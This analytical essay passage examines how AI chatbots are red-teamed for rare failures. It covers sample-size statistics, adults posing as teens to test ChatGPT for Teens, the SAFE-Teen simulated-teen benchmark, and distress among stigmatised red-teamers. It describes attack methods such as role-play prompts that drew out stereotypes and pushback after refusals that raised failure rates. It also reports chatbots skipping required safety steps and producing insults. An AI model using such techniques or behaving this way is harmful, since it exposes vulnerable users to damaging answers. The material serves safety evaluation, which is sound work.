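Here *m* is the number of tests per person, and *r* is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between people. It ranges from 0, when one person's results are no more alike than those of different people, to 1, when they are identical. Stevenson uses the same formula for cows in herds and households in villages. In one example, *r* is 0.2 for whether households in a village still use a donated stove. For non-communicable diseases, *r* is typically between 0 and 0.05.

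The 324 workers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* made 38,961 attacks, or about 120 each. If we assume *r* is 0.1, the design effect is about 12.9 and the effective number of attacks is about 3,000. However, *r* may vary by type of failure, and could be high for insults and low for arithmetic mistakes.

But 3,000 is too high, because the formula assumes that everyone made the same number of attacks. Stevenson gives a version for unequal groups, which replaces *m* with *m*(1 + *CV*²), where *CV* is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. If the 50 or so workers who made 80 percent of the attacks contributed equally to that share, and the other workers contributed equally to the rest, this replacement raises the value from 120 to about 504 and lowers the effective number to about 760.

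| Similarity of one person's attacks (*r*) | Effective number if all 324 were equally active | Effective number if 50 made 80% of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38,961 | 38,961 |
| 0.01 | 17,800 | 6,500 |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 760 |
| 1 | 324 | 77 |

The last row shows the extreme case in which each person repeats the same test. There is then no advantage in measuring more than one test per person, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains for patients of the same medical practice. The number falls below 324 in the right-hand column because the 50 busiest people dominate a simple average.

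If a certain failure never appeared in 38,961 independent attacks, its rate would probably be below 1 in 13,000. With an effective number of 760, the same result would only show that the rate is probably below about 1 in 250. Kaur cautions that using an effective number in this kind of calculation is an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the similarity directly.

When experts adapt each attempt to the last one, Kaur proposes counting the whole campaign as a single trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. A second trial would require a different person or a new random start. By that standard, Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 may amount to only a few trials.

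Skill can make up for a small number of tests, but only where testers know what they are looking for. Kaur imagines a campaign that would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If one such campaign failed, the result would be as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts in a fixed test for a harm that occurs once in a thousand. These percentages are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones by running the same campaign on models it already knows to be unsafe or acceptable.

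### Rare failures among a billion users

Even a very rare failure can affect many people when an assistant has as many users as ChatGPT. If a billion people use an assistant in a week and it seriously fails 1 in 100,000 of them, it fails 10,000 people that week. A developer that chose testers at random from all users and watched each for a week would need about 300,000 testers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

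The number is so large because most of these testers would not be at risk. Suppose that all 10,000 failures happen within a group that makes up 0.1 percent of users, or one million people. The failure rate within that group is 1 percent, so anyone who knew which group was at risk would need only 299 testers from it, a thousandth as many.

Several recent methods try to measure rare failures with fewer tests. The same prompt can produce a refusal many times and a dangerous answer once, so in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's probability of producing a dangerous answer. They do this in a small test, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of prompts. The chance that at least one of many prompts gets a bad answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), which is the detection formula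 with a separate probability for each prompt. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That may be accurate enough for a warning, but with an error that large, a forecast of 10,000 affected people could mean anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000.

Other researchers make the failure more common, measure it and then calculate its original rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with a deliberately unsafe model that produces harmful answers more often. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning, a round of additional training. Ordinary sampling would take a few hundred thousand answers to show whether the training had made one rare failure rarer. The researchers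 instead reverse and exaggerate the effect of the training until the failure is common enough to count.

These methods help with failures that are rare because the model seldom gives a bad answer to a particular prompt. They help much less when a failure is rare because few people would write the prompt. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones, while *Estimating Tail Risks* uses a fixed set of prompts and leaves modeling ordinary users' prompts to future work. A clean result limits the failure rate only for the kinds of prompts in the test, so a model could pass every test prompt and still fail most real users. Kaur found that prompts from two popular safety tests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' questions.

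### What the formulas assume

Stratified testing saves tests only if the developer knows which groups matter. A developer that tried to cover every combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether users are under 18, in debt or writing in a second language, would have 1,024 groups. Running 59 tests for each would take 60,416 tests, about as many as proportional testing needed in the first example. It is also hard to reserve tests for a group defined by a temporary state, such as a manic episode, because nobody can say in advance who will be in that state at a given time.

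Tests may not be independent even when every tester runs only one. If all the testers follow the same instructions, they may all avoid the same subject, and recruiting more people will do little to reveal failures there. A developer could reduce this problem by varying the instructions as well as the testers, and could account for it by treating tests with the same instructions as a cluster when calculating the effective number of tests.

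The formulas also assume that a failure can appear within one session. If a harmful pattern develops only after weeks of use, *f* is zero in single-session tests, so the chance of seeing the failure is zero however large *n* is.

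## Stand-ins for missing users: posing adults, clinicians and simulated users

A developer that needs 59 tests with a small group still has to find someone to carry them out. Few developers would ask a 13-year-old to discuss self-harm with an unfinished model, so they usually use a stand-in. Adults can pose as teenagers, clinicians can draw on what they know about patients, and language models can simulate users in thousands of conversations. Each stand-in copies some features of the missing user and leaves out others, which can change test results.

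### Adults who pose as teenagers

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and settings that ChatGPT turns on for accounts it identifies as belonging to people aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts in what OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* calls "limited high-risk situations". The alerts already covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI was adding eating disorders.

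The Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, spent part of the summer testing ChatGPT through accounts registered to teenagers. It ran the same prompts again after the new version launched, bringing the total across both rounds to more than 4,000. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

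To find out what triggers an alert, testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account. They played four characters: a bereaved 14-year-old who wants a plan to end her life, a 13-year-old who cuts herself, a 17-year-old who is restricting her food after earlier treatment for an eating disorder, and a 16-year-old who purges. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All contained explicit disclosures, but no parent's account received an alert.

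Alerts did arrive in the institute's main test of mental-health prompts, which ran for weeks. Before the launch, testers entered 990 prompts on one account, including 541 that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to call for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers entered 450 prompts on another account, 251 of them equally serious, and two alerts arrived within an hour of the relevant tests.

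The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious a single disclosure is. That may be right, but the accounts that produced alerts were also paid and had received hundreds of crisis-level messages, while those that produced none were free and had received far fewer.

A system that ignored an account's history could have produced the same pattern. The two older accounts produced four alerts from 792 crisis-level prompts, or about one in 200. Suppose every such message has a 1 in 200 chance of triggering an alert, whatever came before it. A new account that sends 20 of them would produce no alert about nine times out of ten, and 13 such accounts would produce no alerts at all about a quarter of the time. Under either explanation, a parent will usually not be alerted to a child's first explicit disclosure.

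### OpenAI's reply and the problem of new accounts

OpenAI objected that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which it says can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). It called the findings "inaccurate" for this reason in a statement quoted by ABC News (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026).

The institute showed OpenAI a draft before publication, and OpenAI responded that alerts start working about three hours after linking. OpenAI later added this to a help article. The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for more than three hours and others had not, but it did not publish how many were in each group. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an account from within the institute, adds that alerts also failed well after the three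 hours had passed.

The missing numbers matter because the test was small. If 13 working accounts produced no alerts, the chance of an alert for an account like these is probably below 21 percent. If only six of the accounts were ready, that limit rises to 39 percent. Even at 39 percent, most such conversations would go unreported, but the test can't show whether the system never reacts to a first disclosure or reacts a third of the time.

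The testers copied what a teenager in trouble might write, but their accounts did not resemble one that a teenager has used for a year. A real user may have linked with a parent long ago and asked about homework and video games ever since. The institute suspects that such a teenager would be no better protected when first disclosing a problem, because the history contains nothing alarming. To test this, testers would have to use accounts in ordinary ways for months before sending the first worrying message.

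New accounts are still worth testing because some parents will link accounts the same evening they become worried. For them, a three-hour delay is a gap in protection, whether or not OpenAI considers it a fault. But results from an account's first hour don't show how well the protections work over the following year.

The same problem affected the test of age prediction, the system that is supposed to move teenagers who have registered as adults into the teen version. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but did not switch the accounts. OpenAI told Fried that the system relies on several signals, can take up to two weeks, and gives users some weaker protections in the meantime. The test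 was therefore too short to show that the system fails, but it does show that a child can spend at least a week without the full teen version.

How testers divide their messages into chats can affect which safeguards they see. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, the testers saw only two reminders to take a break, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. A teenager who opens a new chat for every subject may therefore never see a reminder, and a tester who stays in one chat may get too favourable an impression of the feature.

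### What the posing testers found about crisis support

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answers to those prompts included various kinds of help.

| Help included in the answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
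| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals comes from the fourth row, where 26 percent of answers after the launch contained none of the three resources. The figure had been 23 percent before, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be due to chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, as the share of answers with a hotline dropped from 63 to 3 percent for depression and from 88 to 77 percent for suicide and self-harm. But the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen version may not be the cause.

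OpenAI answered that its larger-scale data shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period. Both claims could be true, because OpenAI counts what all its young users saw, while the institute counts answers to 201 test messages. The increase also may not have come where hotlines were needed. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of the institute's 30 prompts about attention-deficit disorder, although the institute's experts thought none of the 30 warranted one.

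*Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, August 2025) described a watchdog's test in which ChatGPT explained how to hide an eating disorder and composed a suicide letter to a child's parents. By autumn 2026, ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and the institute's clinical reviewers judged much of its advice sound. The failures testers still found were mostly omissions, such as leaving out a hotline or not asking a question like "Are you safe right now?" Before the launch, nearly every answer to a crisis-level prompt contained a question, but afterwards only 13 percent did.

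Posing testers can also find faults that no test of the model alone would reveal, because they use the finished product. When one tester described hearing voices and going four days without sleep, ChatGPT interrupted the conversation to ask which of two responses the user preferred. Another tester was an hour into a conversation about disordered eating when a request to rate the app appeared.

Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, as ABC News notes. It also backed a child-safety ballot measure in California with OpenAI, according to Common Sense Media (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute says in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it has complete editorial independence. Financial ties would be more likely to soften a verdict than to harden it, and this verdict was harsh. However, Common Sense Media also campaigns for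 stricter rules on children's use of AI, which could bias it towards harsh verdicts.

### Meta's contractors

Meta has used the same method on a much larger scale. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026) summarises a *WIRED* investigation, which found that hundreds of contractors had created false under-18 accounts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI. The contracting company Covalen managed the project, known internally as Cannes. A single round, finished in August 2025, included more than 45,000 prompts, over ten times as many as the institute's whole test.

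*WIRED* reviewed one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds concerned suicide and self-harm, hundreds more concerned eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. One contractor posed as a pregnant 13-year-old who wanted to know where to buy pills. The contractors designed the prompts to elicit answers that chatbots should refuse to give. This made the project better suited to finding forbidden answers than the missing questions and hotlines that the institute noticed, and another 45,000 prompts of the same kind would not have changed that.

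Meta calls such testing "a responsible, industry-standard practice" and says it doesn't train its models on the results. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, disagreed after reading a sample of the prompts. She said a long project with accounts "masquerading as children" was not what people in the field usually mean by standard evaluation, and warned that safety could become a cover for anticompetitive practices. All three companies' terms of service prohibit this kind of testing. Some former contractors found the work alarming, and one said colleagues feared that they might be generating or preserving abuse material.

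Secret testing has the advantage that a company can't prepare for it. But Meta never told its rivals about the testing, so they had no chance to correct whatever the contractors found. The institute also tested without OpenAI's help, but it then showed OpenAI its draft, which is how the public learned about the three-hour delay.

### Clinicians as stand-ins for patients

An adult who poses as a suicidal teenager has to imagine what one would say. Clinicians such as psychiatrists have met many such teenagers, so they can supply realistic cases and recognise answers that would make matters worse, as the child-safety practitioners in the study by Cha and colleagues did.

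OpenAI recruits clinicians through its Global Physician Network, a group of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them worked on *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. They wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, rated the safety of answers from different models and advised OpenAI on its approach. In one exercise, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to people in serious distress and agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

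How good 74 percent agreement is depends on how often the clinicians would have agreed by chance. Suppose each clinician marks an answer as acceptable or unacceptable. If half of all verdicts are "acceptable", two clinicians who decide at random will agree 50 percent of the time, and 74 percent is a clear improvement. If 80 percent of verdicts are "acceptable", they will agree 68 percent of the time by chance, and 74 percent is hardly better.

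*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of 18 chatbots, shows a wide gap between clinicians' raw and chance-corrected agreement. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations between a chatbot and a simulated teenager, with three clinicians reviewing each conversation. They recorded whether each safety rule applied and, if so, whether the chatbot met, partly met or missed it. At least two of the three gave the same answer in 612 of 658 cases, or 93 percent, but agreement among all three was only 0.55 out of 1 after correcting for chance. Agreement was easy in most cases because the rule plainly did not apply.

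Some of the disagreement was about values. The clinicians struggled to agree on how actively a chatbot should look for danger, because a question about suicide can uncover a risk but can also raise a worry the teenager didn't have. Discussing their ratings between two rounds narrowed the differences but didn't remove them. Mock and colleagues attribute the differences to the clinicians' varied specialties, workplaces and training.

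Such disagreement also affects the Youth AI Safety Institute's results. The figure of one missed referral in four depends on the psychiatrists' decision that 201 of the 390 prompts warranted a referral. The institute did not calculate how well they agreed. A panel with a different view of mild depression, for example, might have chosen 170 prompts or 230, which would have changed the share of missed referrals.

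Clinicians also know some people much better than others. They meet teenagers who came for help or whose parents brought them, but rarely those who have told nobody. Even their patients may hold things back. Mock and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents often fear a provider will tell their parents. Some of these teenagers may turn to a chatbot because it seems safer than a clinic, and in that case the clinician's memory is least reliable for the users who depend on the chatbot most.

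A panel of clinicians cannot hold tens of thousands of conversations, so in *SAFE-Teen* clinicians write the cases and a language model acts them out.

### How *SAFE-Teen* simulates a teenager

Twelve clinicians in the United States, with two to 26 years of experience, worked on *SAFE-Teen*. Seven answered a public advertisement, which drew more than 100 applications, and passed a paid trial before joining. The other five had worked with the researchers before.

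The test has four stages:

1. A clinician writes a scenario. It sets out the teenager's age, situation and aim, an opening message, facts that may come out later, and what a safe answer would include. The case may come from one patient with identifying details removed, from several patients, from a common pattern or from the clinician's imagination. A second clinician checks whether it sounds realistic. This produced 106 scenarios.
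2. The researchers create different versions of each scenario, 983 in all. In one version the teenager accepts an offer of help, for example, and in another the teenager declines it.
3. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, plays the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. It follows the clinician's outline but writes each message in response to what the chatbot has just written.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reads the conversation and scores it against 22 safety rules, one at a time.

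The researchers ran 32,555 conversations in this way. In about half of them, the chatbot received no special instructions. In the others, it received a "teen-aware" prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and included instructions to put safety first, encourage support from other people and avoid emotional dependence.

When a chatbot refuses a simulated teenager's request, the researchers copy the conversation up to that point and continue it in several ways. In one copy the teenager accepts the refusal, in another they rephrase the request, and in a third they use emotional pressure. Because the copies start out identical, any difference in how often chatbots fail afterwards must come from the teenager's reply or from chance. Human testers can't make this comparison, because the chatbot will answer differently when they try to repeat a conversation.

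The overall failure rate was 43.3 percent without the special instructions and 24.9 percent with them. Every chatbot failed less often with the instructions, but their failure rates still ranged from 7.5 percent for Muse Spark 1.3 at its higher reasoning setting to 43.6 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a rule in a scenario if it broke the rule in any version of that scenario, and they counted only rules that applied. The 43.3 percent figure is therefore not the share of conversations in which chatbots failed, much less the share of teenagers they fail. The clinicians had also chosen difficult situations, so the rates are better suited to comparing chatbots or instructions than to counting harmed users.

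Telling chatbots the user's age reduced failures to discourage emotional dependence from 54 to 15 percent, although many of the improved answers only partly met the rule. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 percent. The instructions had explicitly forbidden emotional dependence, but a chatbot has to recognise an indirect sign of suicide risk before it can respond to it.

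In the copied conversations, failure rates were higher when teenagers pushed back against the chatbot's limit than when they accepted it. The table gives the increases in percentage points.

| Limit that the chatbot should keep | Without special instructions | With teen-aware instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No help with substance misuse | +11.9 | +4.0 |
| No mental-health diagnosis | +11.8 | +9.9 |
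| No personal medication advice | +9.7 | +7.7 |
| No medical diagnosis | +7.3 | +4.5 |

Without the instructions, failures on substance misuse, mental-health diagnosis and medication rose for more than 80 percent of the chatbots. A test that stops at the first refusal would count all these conversations as successes.

Declining help had a similar effect on failures involving emotional dependence. When the teenager turned down a suggestion to talk to someone else, failures rose by 17.6 points without the instructions, but by only 1.6 points with them. The reasoning that nine of the chatbots wrote before each answer was also saved, and it partly explains the effect. In 6 percent of the cases examined, a chatbot identified a risk but decided to skip or postpone a step that the rules required, almost always because the teenager had refused help. Under the clinicians' rules, a refusal was a reason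 to keep trying, but the chatbots treated it as a preference to respect.

*SAFE-Teen* tested the models through their APIs rather than the apps teenagers use, so it could not have found the silent parental alerts, the slow age prediction or the request to rate the app. Its teen-aware prompt also only approximates the instructions, many of them secret, that companies give their own products. Posing testers and simulated users therefore complement each other. The institute tested one real product with about 4,000 prompts, while Mock and colleagues tested 18 models with eight times as many whole conversations.

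### How realistic the simulated teenagers were

Mock and colleagues tried seven models in the role of the teenager, then had four clinicians compare the two best in a blind test. The clinicians read ten conversations and made 12 ratings of each model. They rated GPT-5.6 Terra "very realistic" seven times and "mostly realistic" five times. GPT-5.4 Mini got four "very realistic" ratings, seven "mostly realistic" and one "mixed". Terra's lead is small enough to be due to chance, but the clinicians evidently found both models believable.

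Clinicians rated realism again in the 30 conversations they used to check the scoring, and the researchers inspected some others. No teenager checked any of the replies, and the researchers did not compare them with messages real teenagers had sent to a chatbot. The ratings show that the simulated teenagers matched clinicians' idea of a teenager. If clinicians are wrong about how teenagers write to a chatbot when no adult is present, they could still give top ratings to a simulator that reproduces their mistake.

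The design also made the simulated teenagers more forthcoming than some real ones. If a chatbot never asked about a hidden fact, the simulated teenager brought it up later anyway. A real teenager might never mention it, or might close the app after the third message. This would make the test too easy for chatbots that don't ask questions. But a simulated teenager who keeps going for 20 exchanges gives a chatbot more chances to fail than an impatient one would, so the test may be too easy in some ways and too hard in others.

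Using a single simulator could also favor chatbots from the same company. Terra comes from OpenAI, and so does GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the lowest failure rate without special instructions, at 14 percent. The results don't show that a shared maker helped, but a chatbot might more easily understand messages from a related model. A simple check would be to repeat some of the conversations with another company's model as the teenager.

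### Personas built from labels and from interviews

Many simulations give the model far less detail than a clinician's case history would. They may only tell it to be, say, a 50-year-old African American woman. According to Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*, researchers at the university asked more than 1,500 such personas, played by models such as GPT-4o, to describe themselves and their lives. They then compared the answers with those of 141 real people with similar characteristics.

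The persona of the 50-year-old woman talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might mention one or two of these, but the people in the survey talked more about their work, children, volunteering and health. Shomir Wilson, who co-led the research, said the models "flatten complex identities into stereotypes". The models in the study are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

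The main danger of such personas for a developer is that they make a test look more varied than it is. A thousand simulated users with different ages and ethnic labels may ask about the subjects a model associates with those labels, and hardly ever about a sick parent or a problem at work. The developer would then record tests for every group but miss the subjects that people in those groups bring to an assistant.

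Richer descriptions seem to reduce the problem. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) based its simulated people on long interviews with 1,052 real people about their lives. Both groups answered the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The real participants answered them again two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers twice. The simulated people matched the participants' answers 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own. Accuracy also differed less between racial and political groups than it did in simulations based only on demographic descriptions.

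This is among the best evidence for using simulated people, and it suggests that developers should build them from interviews or real cases instead of labels. But survey questions are clear and have fixed answers, while someone using an assistant has to decide what to ask, which details to include and how to interpret the reply. A model could predict a person's opinions well without making the mistakes that person would make in conversation.

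### Whether simulated users predict what real users do

The most direct way to test a simulation is to give real and simulated people the same task and compare the outcomes. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) did this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, an Oxford-led randomised study later published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical cases from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they liked.

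When given the cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. Participants who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than the control group. These participants chose the right kind of care less than 44.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.3 percent for the models alone.

The researchers then replaced the participants with language models that played patients and spoke in everyday words. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. Real people using the models scored lower than the models did alone, and the simulation reproduced a little over half of that drop. A developer who relied on the simulation would have seen that conversation makes the task harder, but would have expected almost twice as many people to name a relevant condition as actually did.

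The conversations suggest why. Real participants often left out symptoms a doctor would have needed to know. When a model did mention the right condition, participants often failed to pick it out from the other possibilities. A simulated patient has the whole case in its instructions and reads the whole reply, so it is less likely to make either mistake. The same is probably true of the simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen*.

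The models in the Oxford study date from 2024. Newer assistants may ask better questions, which would help real people who leave things out, and newer simulators may be better at imitating those omissions. The comparison is worth repeating with current models before anyone concludes that simulation can't work. If a few hundred real conversations showed that simulated users did too well by a similar margin each time, a developer could correct for that margin in larger simulations instead of repeating the comparison for every test.

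Even the human participants in the Oxford study were partly stand-ins. They were acting out a written case and were not in pain or afraid, so real patients might do worse, or might pay closer attention because their own health was at stake. *SAFE-Teen* has no human comparison, and nobody yet knows whether real teenagers in the same situations would see more or fewer failures than its simulated ones. Clinicians' ratings can't answer this without conversations from real teenagers.

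## Recruiting teenagers and people at risk as testers

Real teenagers could replace or check these stand-ins, but consent rules limit who can take part, and teenagers who lack privacy hold back in what they type. Hurtful answers can also harm the testers who provoke them, and testing for some kinds of material without permission is a crime.

### Parental consent and privacy

US federal rules on research with children generally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. They also limit how much risk a study may pose to children who don't directly benefit from it. The ethics board that approves a study can waive parental permission where it would not protect the child, for example in research on abuse or neglect. The rules apply to research with federal support, so a company that tests its own product on teenagers may fall outside them, though few companies would want to have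 to justify ignoring them.

Cha and colleagues point out that requiring parental consent also tends to exclude the young people at highest risk. If one teenager in ten has serious trouble at home, and 20 percent of those teenagers' parents consent compared with 60 percent of other parents, troubled teenagers will make up only 3.6 percent of the volunteers. Inviting more families or reweighting the results won't bring in teenagers whose parents would never sign the form. A 15-year-old who wants to ask about a violent father will be missing from the test, although her conversations are among those the developer most needs to see.

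Parents are poor substitutes for their children as testers. Cha and colleagues cite a study in which parents and children wanted different things from AI, particularly on privacy.

Young people may also hold back when nobody can promise them confidentiality. A developer cannot honestly promise it, because somebody has to read the conversations, and an adult who reads about abuse may have a legal duty to report it. A teenager who knows this may stick to safe subjects, and the developer then learns how the assistant treats a teenager who is being cautious because an adult will read the conversation. Closer supervision makes the test safer for the teenager, but it also makes the conversation less like one they would have alone.

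Cha and colleagues found a partial way around these problems. They based their test cases on two public collections, one of child abuse and neglect cases across the United States and the other a memorial to children who died because of harms on social media. A language model drafted 100 scenarios, and the researchers chose 12. The records include children who could not have been recruited for a study, either because their parents would never have consented or because the children had died. But the records describe what happened to a child, so an adult or a model still has to make up what that child would have typed.

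### Who may test for images of child abuse

British law treats computer-made indecent images of children much like photographs. According to the campaign group CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), the risk of criminal liability meant that developers could not test whether image generators would produce such images.

In November 2025 the government proposed an exception that would let "authorised testers", such as technology companies and child-protection charities, check models before release (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

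The proposal became law on 29 April 2026 as part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A minister may now permit particular organisations to possess image generators of this kind for purposes such as testing, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, so the change in law did not itself authorise any developer to test. The Act is taking effect in stages, and only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

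This kind of testing will remain limited to a few specialists. An organisation's permission would not cover an ordinary crowdworker or teenage volunteer unless they worked under it, and no responsible organisation would give the task to a teenager. But most of what a developer needs to learn from teenagers does not involve illegal images. For example, a 14-year-old can judge whether an assistant gives useful advice about a stranger who keeps asking for photos.

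### What happened when people tested for prejudice against themselves

Adults who belong to a stigmatised group can consent for themselves, but testing may still hurt them. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how much it hurt 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, which are known by the derogatory word *jibangdae*. Many Koreans regard people who attended these universities as less able, and the prejudice affects hiring, friendships and marriage. People can easily defend it as a judgement of merit, so outsiders may not recognise it as prejudice.

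The researchers advertised on two Korean online forums and warned applicants that they might see offensive content about their education. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, seven showed signs of hyperarousal, a group of trauma symptoms that includes disturbed sleep and constant alertness. The researchers excluded these seven and gave them information about counselling. They selected 20 people aged 19 to 38, including 14 women.

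Each participant had a 20-minute introduction to bias in AI and to red teaming. They then spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot they knew, usually ChatGPT, to produce stereotypes about *jibangdae* graduates. They could use templates the researchers had adapted from earlier work. After a break with an optional breathing exercise, they had an interview and a debriefing.

Participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 of them successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to judge. An attempt took 6.7 exchanges on average, but some took as many as 26.

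Many participants drew on their own lives. One who had worked as a private tutor had heard that parents in certain neighbourhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The participant asked ChatGPT to write a conversation in which a parent interviews a *jibangdae* tutor and then makes discriminatory remarks about him to a friend. ChatGPT added its own insults, including that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence.

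The 63 percent success rate may be unreliable, because participants judged their own attempts and nobody outside the group rated the same answers. The most common method was to have the chatbot play a prejudiced character, which worked in 26 of 37 attempts. Prejudice expressed in a requested role is less worrying than the same prejudice expressed unprompted. In another method, closer to ordinary use, participants stated a prejudice as if it were true, for instance that teammates from *jibangdae* always drag a group project down, to see whether the chatbot agreed. They counted 17 of 25 such attempts as successes.

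Participants also completed psychological questionnaires before and after the task. The table gives each change as Cohen's *d*, here the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Values around 0.5 usually count as medium and values above 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Change after the task | Size (*d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | <0.001 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 | <0.001 |
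| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem (how people value their group) | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 (own calculation) | 0.24 |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | 0.08 (own calculation) | 0.71 |

If individual changes follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.08 means that about 86 percent of people became more distressed. The fall in collective self-esteem is less certain, because its *p*-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and the researchers tested ten outcomes. Individual self-esteem fell slightly, though the researchers conclude that it stayed stable. A study of 20 people would detect a real fall of that size only about one time in five.

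Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart and had begun to accept the chatbot's insults instead of disputing them. Others felt ashamed, or feared that their future would turn out badly. Several took the answers as evidence of what other people secretly think, and one participant said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

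Some participants whose attacks failed felt comforted when the chatbot defended them. But one person whose attacks all failed had repeatedly described their own humiliations to provoke the chatbot, and felt ashamed of trying to get a machine to call them inferior.

Most participants nevertheless looked back on the session positively and wanted to take part again. Fourteen of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short. Participants described pride in their skill, a more critical view of AI and a sense that they were protecting others like them. The people who had run the session conducted the interviews, so some participants may have been positive out of politeness. The positive reports also don't cancel out the distress. A participant could feel both, as did one who was hurt by the AI's answers and proud of having obtained them.

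Excluding the seven applicants with trauma symptoms was responsible, but it probably removed some of the people whom such answers would hurt most. The wider group may therefore feel more distress than the study measured, and a pool recruited this way would lack some of the users a developer most needs to understand. The study had no later follow-up, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

Participants believed that people without their experience could not have asked such probing questions. Kim and colleagues did not test this, because nobody from a prestigious university attempted the same task. In the STAR study, which did make such a comparison, group members and outsiders carried out assigned attacks about equally well. Without a comparison group in Kim and colleagues' study, it is also unclear whether participants were upset because the insults were about them or because anyone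 would find 45 minutes of insults unpleasant.

### How companies treat testers and what they find

A research team with a counselling psychologist available protects testers better than many workplaces do. In interviews for *Organization Matters*, red teamers in China described companies that provided no formal psychological support. One said testers had to take responsibility for their own mental health.

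People with the least authority often did the testing. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One woman recalled that men at her company originally tested for AI-generated pornography. After some complained that it was affecting their lives, managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to leave. This is one person's account, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women, but it shows a risk in recruiting by group. A company could justify giving women all the sexual content by arguing that they are best placed to judge it.

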